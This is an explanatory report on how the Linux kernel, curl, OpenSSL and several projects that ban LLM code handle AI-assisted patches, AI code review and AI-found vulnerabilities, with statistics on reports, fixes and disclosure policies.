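Claude Code wrote Linus Torvalds's October kernel patches for faster file reading, under his direction. Phoronix's *Linus Torvalds "Did What I Preach", Used AI To Make Code Decipherable* describes a second branch he published the same weekend. A developer, Nils Ollrogge, had reported a bug in assoc_array, the kernel's associative array library, and sent a patch. Torvalds found the code too obscure to follow, so he used an LLM to help split its large functions into smaller, more readable ones, then ran the result through a test program outside the kernel. The tests confirmed Ollrogge's bug and found three more, all dating from the library's first commit in 2013.

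AI also helped write this code, though Torvalds's description doesn't separate his own part from the model's. Phoronix credits AI with finding the three extra bugs, while Torvalds credits the test run. He had not merged the patches at the time, and Phoronix expected them to wait for 7.4. In both branches, an unusually expert person directed the tool and checked its output, so the branches are weak evidence about what happens when a newcomer uses the same tool on an unfamiliar driver.

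In networking, AI reviews code and people write, or at least submit, the fixes. Kicinski (2026), in *netdev development stats for 7.0 (and some AI review thoughts)*, reports that the 7.0 cycle was the first in which AI reviewed every patch submitted to the networking list. Chris Mason, who maintains the prompts and the workflow, had recently changed the agent to gather the relevant code before reviewing and delegate parts of the job to sub-agents, which helps with large submissions. The maintainers try to screen the AI's comments.

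Kicinski judged that the tool catches many valid problems, especially in error paths. From a look at the project's internal graphs, he estimated that about 13% of AI reviews were completely wrong or not worth reporting. This rough false-alarm rate doesn't account for bugs the tool misses, which would be harder to measure.

He also thought the reviews had made it harder to get code merged. The average number of versions posted per patch series went up from 1.96 to 2.24, but for single patches it fell slightly, from 1.37 to 1.32. If the AI reviewer were simply stricter, both numbers would probably have gone up. The reviews may have affected only series, which contain more code to object to. A few developers who reposted large series many times may also have pushed up the average. Authors complained most that the reviewer's output varies. It checks for possible problems in a somewhat random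 order, so an author who fixes everything it found can get a new list of complaints on the next version. Kicinski's main worry was that all this would discourage human reviewers, whose activity had slipped a little. The slip may have had nothing to do with AI, because the cycle had 21% fewer networking commits than the one before.

Sashiko, the review bot one developer wanted to use to detect machine-written patches, also only examines code. In its May summary, daily.dev mentions Sashiko's patch reviews separately from patches made with Copilot and Claude Code.

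AI also helps decide which finished patches go into older kernels. According to LWN, somebody has to look through about 100 mainline patches a day to find the five or ten that are suitable for the stable branches. A tool called AUTOSEL has helped with this for years. The first version searched commit messages for keywords, and a newer one uses an LLM that can draw on every earlier backporting decision. AUTOSEL selects patches but doesn't write them, so its mistakes differ from a coding agent's. It can leave out a fix that users need or pick one that breaks an older kernel.

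For a single fix, AI could now help find the bug, write the patch, review it and select it for a stable branch. People can still stop the fix at each step. But the AI checks may not be independent, because a model that makes a mistake when writing a patch may well overlook the same mistake when reviewing it.

### Fewer bugs in BPF, fewer reviewers in memory management

Alexei Starovoitov maintains BPF, the subsystem that lets users run small programs inside the kernel after checking that they are safe. He told Torvalds that fixes there were now arriving faster than new bug reports. Linuxiac reports that Torvalds passed this on with the release of 7.4-rc2 on 8 November, adding that most other areas hadn't reached that point but that the situation might be starting to improve.

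BPF's backlog is shrinking if the fixes are for bugs that people had already reported. But fixes can outnumber reports without reducing the backlog if many are for unreported bugs, where the same tool found the bug and wrote the fix. Linuxiac gives no figures that would distinguish these cases. Either way, users would have fewer bugs, provided the fixes are good.

In memory management, Lorenzo Stoakes announced the same month that he was giving up several review roles. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* lists them as core code, memory reclaim, huge pages, Rust and miscellaneous parts. He kept his other duties, planned to finish the patches he was working on and offered to help occasionally. He wrote that slop had at first been rare, then came weekly, then every few days, and was now "pretty much half of what I see, if not more". A month earlier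 he had argued that such submissions kill a project when a thousand of them land on two or three people.

Stoakes's figure of one half is also an impression, and it describes submitted patches, while the commit counts include only accepted ones. A patch he rejects after an hour of review is not counted. The volume of slop could double without adding a commit, and the totals might even fall if it kept reviewers from good patches. Torvalds mostly sees work that subsystem maintainers have already filtered, which may be part of why he sounds more cheerful than they do. TNW notes that the kernel's guidelines on generated content let maintainers give such patches low priority or reject them without a detailed review. This saves time only after a maintainer has recognised a patch as slop, which takes longest when the patch looks careful.

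Kicinski said during the 7.3 cycle that the networking maintainers were "completely overwhelmed", even though they were using several leading models to help review patches. He cautioned that LLMs "can only do so much".

### Long-term support and the way to operators

Version 7.4 isn't out yet. On 30 November 2026 the newest stable kernel was 7.3.7, according to OpenNET's list, and TecAdmin expects 7.4 around 20 December or a week later. Version 7.4 probably won't be the LTS kernel. On 2 November, in reply to Torvalds's announcement, Kroah-Hartman said he planned to use 7.3 instead and that only "something really crazy" would change this. TecAdmin, which quotes him, adds that the choice isn't formal until kernel.org lists the version as longterm. Root.cz's *Linux 7.3 bude příštím LTS jádrem, předpokládá Greg Kroah-Hartman* also reports that he expects 7.3 to be the LTS kernel.

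Choosing 7.3 as the LTS kernel would break with Kroah-Hartman's habit of picking the last release of the year. In an old post about version 5.4, he warned that he would pick a different release if people submitted poor code just to get it into the LTS kernel. Choosing 7.3 before the 7.4 cycle ends removes the temptation to do that, whether or not he had AI patches in mind.

If he did choose 7.4 after all, distributions and device makers that move from one LTS kernel to the next would get the changes from its record merge window, along with everything else added since 6.18, the previous LTS release. They would then run that kernel for years. Versions 6.12 and 6.18 are both supported until the end of 2028. If he chooses 7.3, they will get a kernel in which contributors declared AI help for about a tenth of the last cycle's commits, and the new features of 7.4 will reach them only in a later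 LTS release.

Many of the AI-driven error-path corrections are small enough to backport to the stable branches, so a Debian 13 server on kernel 6.12 can receive an LLM-written fix from 7.4 without running 7.4.

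## curl: AI tools for finding bugs, human authors for code

In the kernel, it is often unclear whether an AI tool wrote a fix or only prompted someone to write it. curl's records are clearer because they usually name both the finder of a flaw and the person who fixed it. In these cases, AI tools have mostly found the flaws and people have fixed them. In October 2026, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* that the project had received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months, all involving AI to some extent. He infers this from their wording, length and detail, since few reporters say which tool they used.

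### The guidelines of May 2025

Stenberg lost patience with AI-generated reports in May 2025. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) copied to his blog, he announced a new question on HackerOne, the website where curl receives vulnerability reports. Reporters now had to state whether they had used AI to find the problem or write the report, and those who had could expect follow-up questions. He would immediately ban anyone who sent slop. He wrote that the project had not yet seen a single valid security report made with AI help. Six days later, in *AI guidelines*, Stenberg (2025) asked curl's mailing list for comments on a written policy.

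curl's contributor guide now includes the policy, which is strictest about security reports. People who used an AI tool to look for problems must say so and check that each problem exists. They should write the report themselves instead of pasting the tool's text, which tends to be too long and may contain invented details. The project bans people who submit made-up reports.

For pull requests, the guide doesn't require contributors to disclose AI use. The project accepts code written with AI help if it meets the normal requirements, such as clear style, documentation and tests. Contributors must make sure they are allowed to submit the code, whether or not they used AI. As a rule of thumb, if someone can tell that AI helped with a contribution, its author has more work to do. Open Source Security's *curl vs AI with Daniel Stenberg* (2025) explains that the policy focuses on code quality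 because many developers already use assistants such as GitHub Copilot.

The guide also welcomes AI translation from people who don't write English easily. It suggests they mention the tool so that maintainers don't mistake a robotic tone for slop.

The kernel project did roughly the opposite when it asked for a tag on AI-assisted patches. curl's choice makes sense because its maintainers were losing time to security reports. They have to investigate every report urgently, and a convincing fake can take hours to disprove. A pull request can wait, and it goes through automated tests and review no matter who or what wrote it. But the choice also means curl's git history was never meant to record AI use. The project doesn't use the DCO either. According to its guide, contributors who add a Signed-off-by line needn't bother removing it.

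### From false reports to too many real ones

In his weekly email of 17 August 2025, Stenberg reported more than thirty false alarms in a row, followed by a real flaw that he thought someone had found with AI. Big Sleep, an AI agent that Google built to search for unknown vulnerabilities, had found the flaw. In his email of 19 September, he wrote that the project had received two reports whose demonstration code didn't use curl. In the same week it also received several very accurate reports, mostly from the security researcher Joshua Rogers, who was also using AI tools.

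The false reports continued, and the project stopped paying for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". It also moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub. That turned out to be a mistake, and the project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without payments.

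In April, Stenberg wrote that slop was "not a problem anymore". Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the security team confirmed about 15 or 16% of them as vulnerabilities, slightly more than in 2024, before the flood of AI reports. Many others described ordinary bugs. At the start of the month, he had complained that he was spending hours on reports every day.

Better AI tools are a likelier explanation for most of this change than the end of the bounty. They had already produced accurate reports in September, while the bounty was still running. Ending the bounty probably did drive away some people who were only after money, but if money had been the main reason for the reports, their number should have fallen, and it doubled.

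Stenberg's experience also seems to contradict that of Lorenzo Stoakes, who said in November that about half of the kernel work he saw was slop. Part of the difference may be that Stoakes was reviewing patches rather than bug reports. AI-assisted reports to curl now often include a reproducer, which a maintainer can run to see whether the bug is real, but no similar test can show that a patch suits the design of the surrounding code.

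By May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. The share confirmed as vulnerabilities was back at its 2024 level, so there were at least four times as many real flaws to fix. For each one, somebody had to assess the danger, write a patch, work out which versions it affected and publish an advisory. Stenberg was working about fifty hours a week before the reports increased, and he wrote that his wife had now expressed concern about his hours for the first time.

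In April, Stenberg guessed that curl might publish close to fifty vulnerabilities in 2026. Three releases between June and October brought fifty. According to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, version 8.21.0 fixed eighteen, a record at the time, including one from 2001. *25 years on Apple computers* gives ten for 8.22.0, and Stenberg announced twenty-two for 8.23.0. Of the forty in 8.21.0 and 8.23.0, all but one were of LOW or MEDIUM severity on curl's four-level scale.

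### The July pause and public reports

Stenberg announced on 15 June, in *curl summer of bliss* (2026), that the project would not handle vulnerability reports in July. Customers with paid support contracts kept their service, and ordinary issues and pull requests stayed open on GitHub. He postponed the next release by two weeks to leave time for any backlog. The project began accepting reports again on 3 August.

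After the pause, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *What the bliss taught us* that it was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. One person sent a report to his private address, and he ignored it. The maintainers had time for queued pull requests and for parts of the code they had neglected. No companies bought support contracts to get around the pause, so he concluded that commercial users weren't worried.

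He admitted that he didn't know whether attackers had gained from it, though he would be surprised if they had. Six weeks after the pause, an Anthropic researcher reported the HIGH-severity flaw that led the project to bring its October release forward. If the researcher had found it in July, the report would have had to wait until August.

The pause did not reduce the number of reports for long. Since 26 October 2026 the project has asked people to report LOW and MEDIUM flaws as public issues on GitHub and to use HackerOne only for more severe ones. More than 90% of submissions in recent years would have qualified as public issues. Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* explains how outsiders can follow each report through a set of labels and challenge the maintainers' verdict. The project hopes they will also help with fixes and advisories. Stenberg accepts that attackers now have slightly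 longer to exploit minor flaws. The change may also bring in more AI-written code, since anyone with a coding agent can now pick up a published flaw and submit a patch.

### What the scans found

The maintainers also welcome AI scans of the whole codebase, which has almost 180,000 lines of C (Stenberg 2025, *A new breed of analyzers*). They already ran several conventional analysers on it and fixed everything those tools flagged, so they were surprised when Rogers sent them over two hundred suspected problems in September 2025. He had found most of them with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. Further lists from him and from Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle brought the total to more than four hundred.

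Stenberg thinks the AI tools found so much because they can read code without building it. curl can be built with many libraries and for many operating systems, and a conventional analyser checks only the combination that somebody has built. AI tools can also detect when a comment contradicts the code below it, or when curl misuses another library.

By May 2026, scans with ZeroPath, Aisle's tool and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to 200 to 300 merged bug fixes in eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of the findings were vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *Release presentation* reports more than 250 bug fixes in version 8.21.0. With a release about every eight weeks and a similar number of fixes in each, these scans would account for roughly a sixth to a quarter of all bug fixes in that period. The estimate leaves out fixes for flaws that other researchers found with AI.

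In April, Anthropic said its Mythos model was too good at finding security flaws for a general release, and offered open-source projects access through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg signed a contract but never got access, so someone who had it scanned curl for him. The report arrived on 6 May and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability (Stenberg 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*).

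In late October the curl maintainer Max Dymond signed the project up for Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that scans important open-source projects. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes the team's assessment of the 45 claimed vulnerabilities that Anthropic sent on 5 November.

| Scan | Claimed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rogers's first list, September 2025 | over 200 suspected problems | about 50 bug fixes |
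| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 vulnerabilities | 1 vulnerability, 1 ordinary bug, 3 false positives |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 vulnerabilities | 5 vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, 4 false positives |

All six confirmed vulnerabilities from the two Anthropic scans were of LOW severity. OSS Scanner's 11% confirmation rate is below the average for reports in 2026, but the project had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. The scanner was good at finding bugs but judged their importance poorly, and many were problems that no user had ever run into. In one case it misread the code as doing the opposite of what it did, and its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

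Stenberg concluded in May that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing", since it had not done noticeably better than earlier tools. He said he was judging from a single codebase, and the earlier tools had already removed the easier bugs. According to the Mythos report, the scan covered HTTP/2 and found no memory-safety vulnerabilities. In September Luna Tong, the Anthropic researcher, used OSS Scanner to find the HIGH-severity flaw, a memory-safety bug in curl's HTTP/2 code. Either the May scan missed it or a later change introduced it, but in both cases a disappointing scan is poor evidence that little remains to be found.

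### Who wrote the fixes

Stenberg's advisory for the first Big Sleep finding, *Out of bounds read for cookie path* (2025), credits Google's agent with the report and Stenberg with the patch. Curl's vulnerability data lists Anthropic as the finder of a flaw in WebSocket transfers and the maintainer Stefan Eissing as the developer of the fix. According to Doroshev's *This Week in Changelogs*, when Codex Security found that two options shared the same value by mistake, the developer who had introduced the error corrected it. Three people had reviewed the original change without noticing the error. The maintainers resolved one of Rogers's early findings by removing support for Kerberos authentication over FTP, which was already broken.

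People also had to write most of the fixes for OSS Scanner's findings, and eleven of the reported bugs were still unfixed about two weeks after the email. The maintainers could have fixed the bugs much faster if the scanner's suggested patches had been reliable.

The credits list people but not their tools, so Eissing or Stenberg could have used an AI assistant for any of these fixes. Stenberg also encourages people who report a vulnerability to include a patch, because even one that is 80% right saves the team work. The maintainers then revise it with the reporter. Some AI-written lines have probably entered curl this way, in commits that credit only people.

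### "A human in control"

In *A human in control* (June 2026), Stenberg places himself between people who let agents merge code that nobody has read and people who reject anything connected with AI. He argues that human reviewers are much better than AI reviewers at keeping a change consistent with the project's design. But in a complicated pull request, AI reviewers often find one or two more problems after the human reviewers have no more objections, and most of these are worth fixing.

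Responsibility stays with the maintainers: "We stand for every bit of code we merge – as humans." He doesn't claim that people must type all the code. He considers writing the first version of a change easy compared with maintaining it for decades, and he wants to know how curl works so that he can maintain it. He is stricter about communication than about code. He wants contributors to explain themselves in their own words and considers it rude to paste a long AI-generated text into a discussion.

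The project's practice is a little looser than "AI reviews in addition to human reviews" might suggest. Doroshev describes a pull request in which Stenberg extended curl's file-size limit to protect against zip bombs, small compressed files that expand enormously. Five AI bots reviewed the change, and Stenberg, the only person who took part, decided to merge it.

### How many commits declare AI help

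The curl project doesn't publish a figure for how much agent code it accepts, and there appears to be none published elsewhere. Nesbitt (2026), in *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages*, searched 5,682 repositories for explicit marks of AI use, but the article doesn't give a result for curl. Its data file has a row for every repository scanned, so readers could look up curl's share there if curl was included.

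A script that treated every Assisted-by line as a sign of AI use would count some human helpers in curl as AI tools. In the kernel the line meant someone had used an AI tool, but curl's guide lists it among the ordinary ways to credit a helper. Nesbitt's unfiltered results included "Assisted-By: Daniel Stenberg", so the scanner had to check whether each line named a tool or a person.

At least one curl commit did list an AI model as co-author. In early 2026, a contributor whose profile picture was a robot submitted a change to speed up two checksum functions on PowerPC processors, with Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. The faster code works only if the processor stores the lowest byte of a number first. PowerPC processors can use either order, and the contributor reported testing the change on a machine that uses that order. The maintainers merged the change, then reverted it a few days later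 after another developer pointed out the mistake. A commit count would still include it, although none of its code remains.

One person's habits could considerably change the share of curl commits that declare agent use. Stenberg (2026) calculates in *My first 20,000 curl commits* that he had written 53% of all commits by January. If he started using a coding agent that added its name to his commits, the declared share would jump without any change in policy. Newcomers matter too, since 29 of the 43 people who wrote commits for version 8.22.0 had never written one for curl before. The maintainers know little about how newcomers work, and the guidelines don't require newcomers to tell them.

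Agents can produce code like curl's in bulk. In November, Stenberg discussed outside projects whose agents had converted curl's 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust, none of which entered curl. Meanwhile, the curl project had merged over 300 commits, so the copies were already out of date.

The two or three hundred fixes prompted by AI scans wouldn't raise curl's declared share either, unless the developers also marked that they had used AI to write them. Commits that fix Rogers's findings credit "Joshua's sarif data", named after the file format of his lists. A count of AI authorship correctly leaves out such a fix if a person wrote it, so the declared share can stay close to zero even when AI tools' findings determine much of the maintainers' daily work.

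## OpenSSL: disclosure written into the contributor contract

On 10 June 2026, OpenSSL announced a policy for anyone who uses AI to produce a non-trivial part of a contribution. They must add an Assisted-by trailer to the commit, and they must have signed a new version of the project's contributor license agreement (CLA), in which they promise to disclose AI help. The curl project doesn't require contributors to disclose AI help with code, and the kernel project stopped asking for disclosure in October 2026.

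OpenSSL said it acted at that point because AI coding tools had improved dramatically in about a year and because it was getting more pull requests that seemed to come at least partly from AI models. The tools had earlier been so error-prone that veteran developers tended to avoid them. The project's old CLA didn't fit such pull requests because it assumed that the contributor was the author of the code and could truthfully promise that it was original.

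### Who has to sign and declare

The policy applies to every public OpenSSL repository, and to committers as well as outside contributors. OpenSSL counts AI use as non-trivial when a tool has generated "meaningful code, logic, or documentation". Single-line completion, reformatting and spell-checking don't count. Contributors who are unsure should declare the AI use.

OpenSSL's threshold for disclosure is clearer than any the kernel has set for its tag, though some cases remain doubtful. Someone who gets an algorithm from a chatbot and then types the code by hand should probably declare it, because the tool supplied the logic. Someone who writes their own fix for a bug that an AI tool found doesn't have to, so counting trailers will miss most of the effect of AI bug-finding, as in curl.

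The trailer gives the tool and the model, plus the version if the contributor knows it, as in "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-sonnet-4-6". This is nearly the kernel's original format. Contributors who used several tools can add several trailers.

Contributors who signed the old CLA can keep contributing under it as long as they don't use AI for anything non-trivial. If they do, they must sign version 1.1 in full, because OpenSSL doesn't let them agree to the AI clauses separately. Companies with employees assigned to OpenSSL can sign a corporate agreement, which now has the same AI clauses, but OpenSSL's *Contributor Agreements* also requires each developer to sign as an individual.

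Newcomers presumably sign version 1.1 whether or not they use AI, since it is the current version. In the kernel, according to Christian Brauner, it was people outside the core group who mostly ignored the tag. OpenSSL at least shows newcomers the requirement before it accepts substantial code from them, although some will surely sign without reading it.

AI-assisted code must meet the same standards as any other code, and maintainers can reject a submission that falls short or ask for changes. A human must have directed the work and reviewed the result, so an agent can't contribute on its own. The policy sets no penalty for hiding AI use, and a missing trailer is as hard to detect as in the kernel.

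### A new function and a spelling correction

Suppose Ana, the contributor in the kernel example, has a coding agent write a new OpenSSL function and its tests. She first signs version 1.1 of the CLA, using the author email address that will appear in her commits. If she is contributing for her employer, the employer may have to complete the updated corporate agreement. She also checks that the agent's terms of use let her contribute the output.

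She then has to read, understand and test the code. The tests need as much attention as the function, because an agent that misunderstood the task may have written tests that confirm its misunderstanding. If she has reason to think that a passage reproduces someone else's code, she must leave it out. Her commit message might look like this:

```
Add a function to compare two certificate lists

Return 1 if both lists hold the same certificates in any order.
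Add tests for empty lists, duplicates and failed allocations.

Assisted-by: ExampleAgent:example-model-2
```

After that she opens a pull request, and the maintainers review it like any other.

Later Ana corrects a misspelled function name in a manual page. She adds the line "CLA: trivial" to the commit message. If the reviewers agree in the pull request that the change is trivial, she needs no CLA for it. She also needs no Assisted-by trailer, even if an AI spell-checker pointed out the mistake. But if she has the agent rewrite the whole paragraph, the result is AI-generated documentation, so the full procedure applies again.

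### What the new clauses are for

The agent's function raises two copyright questions, the first of which is whether anybody owns it. OpenSSL says that in most jurisdictions copyright protects only works by human authors, and generally not work that is entirely AI-generated. If nobody owns the function, Ana has no copyright in it to license to the OpenSSL Software Foundation, and the CLA was written to grant that license.

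Under clause 8(c), Ana doesn't claim to own any AI-generated material that copyright doesn't protect, and the Foundation accepts the material on that basis. OpenSSL can still distribute the function, but anyone else can copy it without following OpenSSL's licence. This matters little to the project because its licence, Apache 2.0, already allows reuse in proprietary products on light conditions. It would matter more for the kernel, since the GPL's requirement to share source code depends on copyright.

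Ana may also have rewritten half of the function herself, and it is hard to predict which parts a court would then protect. The contract doesn't require her to identify those parts. In clause 8(b), she promises that she owns whatever is protected or has permission to license it, and clause 8(c) covers the rest.

The function may also belong to somebody else. A model may reproduce code from its training data, which can infringe copyright even if nobody owns the rest of the output. In clauses 8(a) and 9(d), Ana states that "to the best of [her] knowledge" her contribution doesn't infringe anyone's rights. This is a weak assurance, since she can't check it any better than a kernel contributor can. In clause 8(a) she also promises, without that qualification, that she holds all the rights needed to grant the licences. If that promise is read literally, she could break it in good faith.

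The rest of clause 9 covers how Ana used the tool:

- Under 9(a), she has disclosed the AI use as the project's guidelines require. Leaving out the trailer is then a false statement in a contract as well as a breach of project rules.
- Under 9(b), she has reviewed and understood the output, so the maintainers have somebody who should be able to answer questions about it.
- Under 9(c), she has followed the tool's terms of use, including any about who owns the output. Without this, OpenSSL might accept code that an AI company had reserved rights in.

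The kernel's DCO doesn't mention AI, while OpenSSL's CLA includes specific promises about it, made to a named organisation that can produce the signed document in a dispute. Neither document lets a project verify whether a model wrote the code or copied it.

The clauses also can't protect OpenSSL from a change in the law. Twisted's *AI Policy*, which appears in a preview build of the Python networking library's documentation, bans AI-generated code partly for this reason. Courts have so far tended to rule that AI output has no copyright, but many lawyers still argue that it is a derivative work of the training material. Twisted's developers point out that they couldn't easily remove the code if that view prevailed, and OpenSSL would have the same difficulty. Ana's promises would help little, since a volunteer could hardly pay for the damage. The trailers would help more, because developers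 could use them to find declared commits from a particular model, which was also the purpose of the kernel's tag. But the developers would still have to replace that code and anything built on it since.

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software projects, has published advice for contributors who use AI, and OpenSSL's rules match only part of it. According to Help Net Security's *Best practices for AI in open-source work* (2026), the Conservancy wants the commit log to name the AI system and describe what it did. OpenSSL's trailer, like the kernel's old tag, has no place for that description. The Conservancy also wants contributors to archive their prompts, which OpenSSL doesn't require.

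It describes copyleft licences such as the GPL as the safest choice for AI-assisted code, because the common models were trained on well-known copyleft code. Copyleft licences require modified versions to keep the same licence. OpenSSL's licence isn't copyleft, so by this reasoning the project is taking more of a risk than the kernel.

### Who wrote the security fixes

OpenSSL's announcement gives no figure for how much AI-assisted code the project has accepted. According to the announcement, pull requests that look AI-made have increased, and engineers at the OpenSSL Corporation and the OpenSSL Foundation have experimented with AI models for tedious jobs such as refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does).

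Security work is better documented, and AI-driven activity there has grown quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, an opinion piece from inside OpenSSL, puts security reports and enquiries at about nine a month in 2025 and as many as 70 a month now. Just over 400 reports in twelve months led to 43 published vulnerabilities, or roughly one in ten. Some of the others were probably duplicates. Eight people share credit for finding one flaw published in April, and the project received three separate reports of another flaw within three weeks that summer.

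Ordinary work is piling up too. Arab48's *اكتشاف الثغرات أسرع من إصلاحها* (2026) describes a review that OpenSSL published in May. The project had dealt with 1,188 issues in a year, helped by two new engineers funded by the Sovereign Tech Fund, a German public programme. Yet in most of the recent months it still received more issues than it closed, and it attributed part of the increase to AI tools. Many of these issues are requests for features or better documentation rather than bug reports.

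For each vulnerability, OpenSSL credits the people who found it and the people who developed the fix. The next table shows how many of these credits include someone from Aisle, Anthropic or OpenAI, or an outside researcher working with one of them. The August figures come from Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [25th August 2026]*, and the others from OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6*.

| Published in 2026 | Flaws | AI company among finders | AI company among developers of the fix |
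|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 12 | 12 | 5 |
| 7 April | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 9 June | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| 25 August | 9 | 2 | 1 |

The June row includes only flaws that affect version 3.6. The table also leaves out one flaw from March, which the OpenSSL developer Viktor Dukhovni found and fixed.

AI companies helped find 29 of these 45 flaws and helped fix 11 of those 29. Other people fixed the remaining 18 without the companies' help, according to the credits, including the only two of the 45 rated High severity. Stanislav Fort of Aisle found one of these two, and Thai Duong of the security company Calif.io found the other in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic. Igor Ustinov fixed both.

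As in curl, the credits don't show who used an AI tool, so the August figure may be low only because more of the people who use these tools now work elsewhere.

Most of the information for 2025 comes from the company Aisle. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its claim to have found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities with 2025 identifiers. Ten of those 13 were disclosed with the January 2026 release and the other three with the autumn 2025 release. Aisle says it also proposed the fixes OpenSSL used for those three.

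Fort claims in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that half of Aisle's findings up to April shipped with fixes by the company. This agrees with OpenSSL's credits, which name Aisle researchers in seven fixes from January and April and three from 2025, or ten for the twenty findings. But these fixes could be the work of Aisle's employees, its AI system or both.

Aisle says two of the April fixes used patches that its automated platform generated. OpenSSL credits Aisle researchers with exactly two fixes in that release, one jointly with Alex Gaynor of Anthropic. Aisle's claim is the most direct one that AI-written code has entered OpenSSL, though the company sells the platform. If it is true, the patches went in two months before the policy, under an agreement written with human authors in mind.

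In June, all three fixes involving an AI company were joint work. OpenSSL credits two of them to Gaynor, one jointly with Bob Beck and the other with Dukhovni and Norbert Pócs. Daniel Kubec developed the third with Joshua Rogers, who had sent curl the long lists of suspected bugs and is now credited under Aisle.

The August fix is the first in these lists that the new policy would have covered. Filipe Casal of the security company Trail of Bits reported the flaw on 25 June and developed the fix. Mraz credits him with doing both "in collaboration with OpenAI". OpenSSL was passing a name supplied by the other computer to a function that expected a format string (a template for printing text), so a malicious name could crash the program. Programmers usually correct this mistake by adding a fixed template, which takes a few characters. If an OpenAI model wrote a non-trivial part of the fix, Casal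 had to add an Assisted-by trailer, but a fix that short might well count as trivial.

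## Projects that refuse AI-generated code

OpenSSL makes contributors promise that they have the rights to any AI-assisted code they submit. Several other widely used projects doubt that anyone can honestly promise this, so they refuse such code. Their rules, usually called bans, differ in what they forbid, and most still let contributors use AI tools to find bugs.

### Seven projects and their rules

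NLnet Labs develops software, including Unbound and NSD, for the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Its *LLM Policy* (2026), revised on 26 June, requires a human to write all code and documentation. The one exception is for bug and vulnerability reports, which may include a fix suggested by an LLM because it can help maintainers find the cause. Contributors may also use LLMs for analysis and review if they verify the results and disclose the use.

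OpenLDAP makes directory software, which many organisations use to store user accounts and check log-ins. The project refused AI-written code before it had a written rule against it. By July 2024 Howard Chu, its chief architect, had turned down a GPT-written patch even though he thought its approach made sense. He called LLM code plagiarised "by definition" and said the project would look into writing its own version of the patch. The project added a written policy on 1 April 2026 (Gibson-Mount, *Update contributing page to note no AI generated code*).

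Later, Carsten Höger sent OpenLDAP a bug report and a patch, both generated by Claude Opus 4.8. He had tested the patch on the production system where the problem occurred. Chu thanked him for the report but told him that nobody would read the attachment. When Höger asked if this applied even to a fix that improved the code, Chu answered that Höger was not its original author. NLnet Labs would have allowed its maintainers to look at such a patch for clues.

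OpenJDK develops the standard implementation of Java. Its Governing Board had AI contributions on its agenda in November 2024, according to the board's minutes (OpenJDK, 2024), and approved an interim policy seventeen months later. The policy, described in InfoQ's *Oracle's OpenJDK Bans Generative AI Contributions While Oracle's GraalVM Allows Them*, bans LLM output from all contributions, including code, emails, wiki pages and bug tracker entries. Contributors can't submit a hundred-line AI-generated patch even if they rewrite ten of its lines. They may use AI privately to understand, debug and review the code.

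NetBSD, a Unix-like operating system, presumes that LLM-generated code is "tainted". Its *Commit Guidelines* require developers to get written approval from core, the group that governs the project, before they commit such code. The guidelines already told developers not to commit tainted code, and to ask whoever wrote any code that wasn't their own whether they had copied it. The project added LLM output to this rule in May 2024, as the email thread *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024) shows. The presumption fits the older rule, since nobody can question the people who wrote a model's training data. In the forum thread *Will FreeBSD adopt a No-AI policy or such?*, a FreeBSD user quotes the NetBSD wording and describes installing NetBSD in case FreeBSD chooses a laxer policy.

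Gentoo is a Linux distribution that provides recipes for building other projects' software from source. Its council voted unanimously on 14 April 2024 to forbid any content created "with the assistance of" AI language tools (Górny, 2024, *AI policy approved*). This wording is the broadest of the seven and, read strictly, covers a recipe that someone typed by hand after asking a chatbot for help. Debian debated a draft resolution on AI-assisted contributions in early 2026, but the discussion died down without a vote (Brockmeier, 2026, *Debian decides not to decide on AI-generated contributions*).

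musl is a small C library that some Linux systems, such as Alpine Linux, use instead of glibc. Its maintainer Rich Felker posted draft rules to the mailing list in October 2024. They ask people not to submit AI-generated code, and to disclose the use of AI in bug reports. In August 2025 he suggested that reporters with weak English should write in their own language instead of using an AI translator, so that he could choose a translation tool he trusted. zyxhere (2025), in *Proposed "AI" policies*, quotes this clause, which is the opposite of curl's advice.

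*Proposed "AI" policies* (Felker, 2026) added two stricter rules in March. Anyone who has tried to write a change with AI should stay away from that part of musl, as if they had read leaked proprietary code. Regular contributors should also avoid reviewing AI-written patches, because any ideas they got from the review would partly derive from the patch.

Felker wrote in the same message that he was "thinking about" putting the rules on musl's website. A later list, *open source ai contribution policies*, still describes them as tentative, so he probably never formally adopted them. But he does apply them. On 1 August 2026, Lukas Gottschall submitted a patch to help programmers debug sleeping threads on seven processor architectures, saying that Claude had written it and that he had reviewed it by hand. Felker replied in under two hours that this was "not something we can even look at". In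 *add-cfi generators* (2026), Gottschall calls Felker's concerns reasonable and says Felker privately assured him that the problem would get attention.

GCC, the compiler collection that many projects use to build their code, adopted a partial ban in July 2026. Its *AI Policy* bars "legally significant" contributions that contain or derive from LLM output. *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (2026) puts that threshold at roughly 15 lines. Maintainers may accept smaller pieces if contributors mark them, and AI-written test cases of any length.

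Suppose Ana has an LLM look for bugs in each project, and it finds one and writes a three-line fix.

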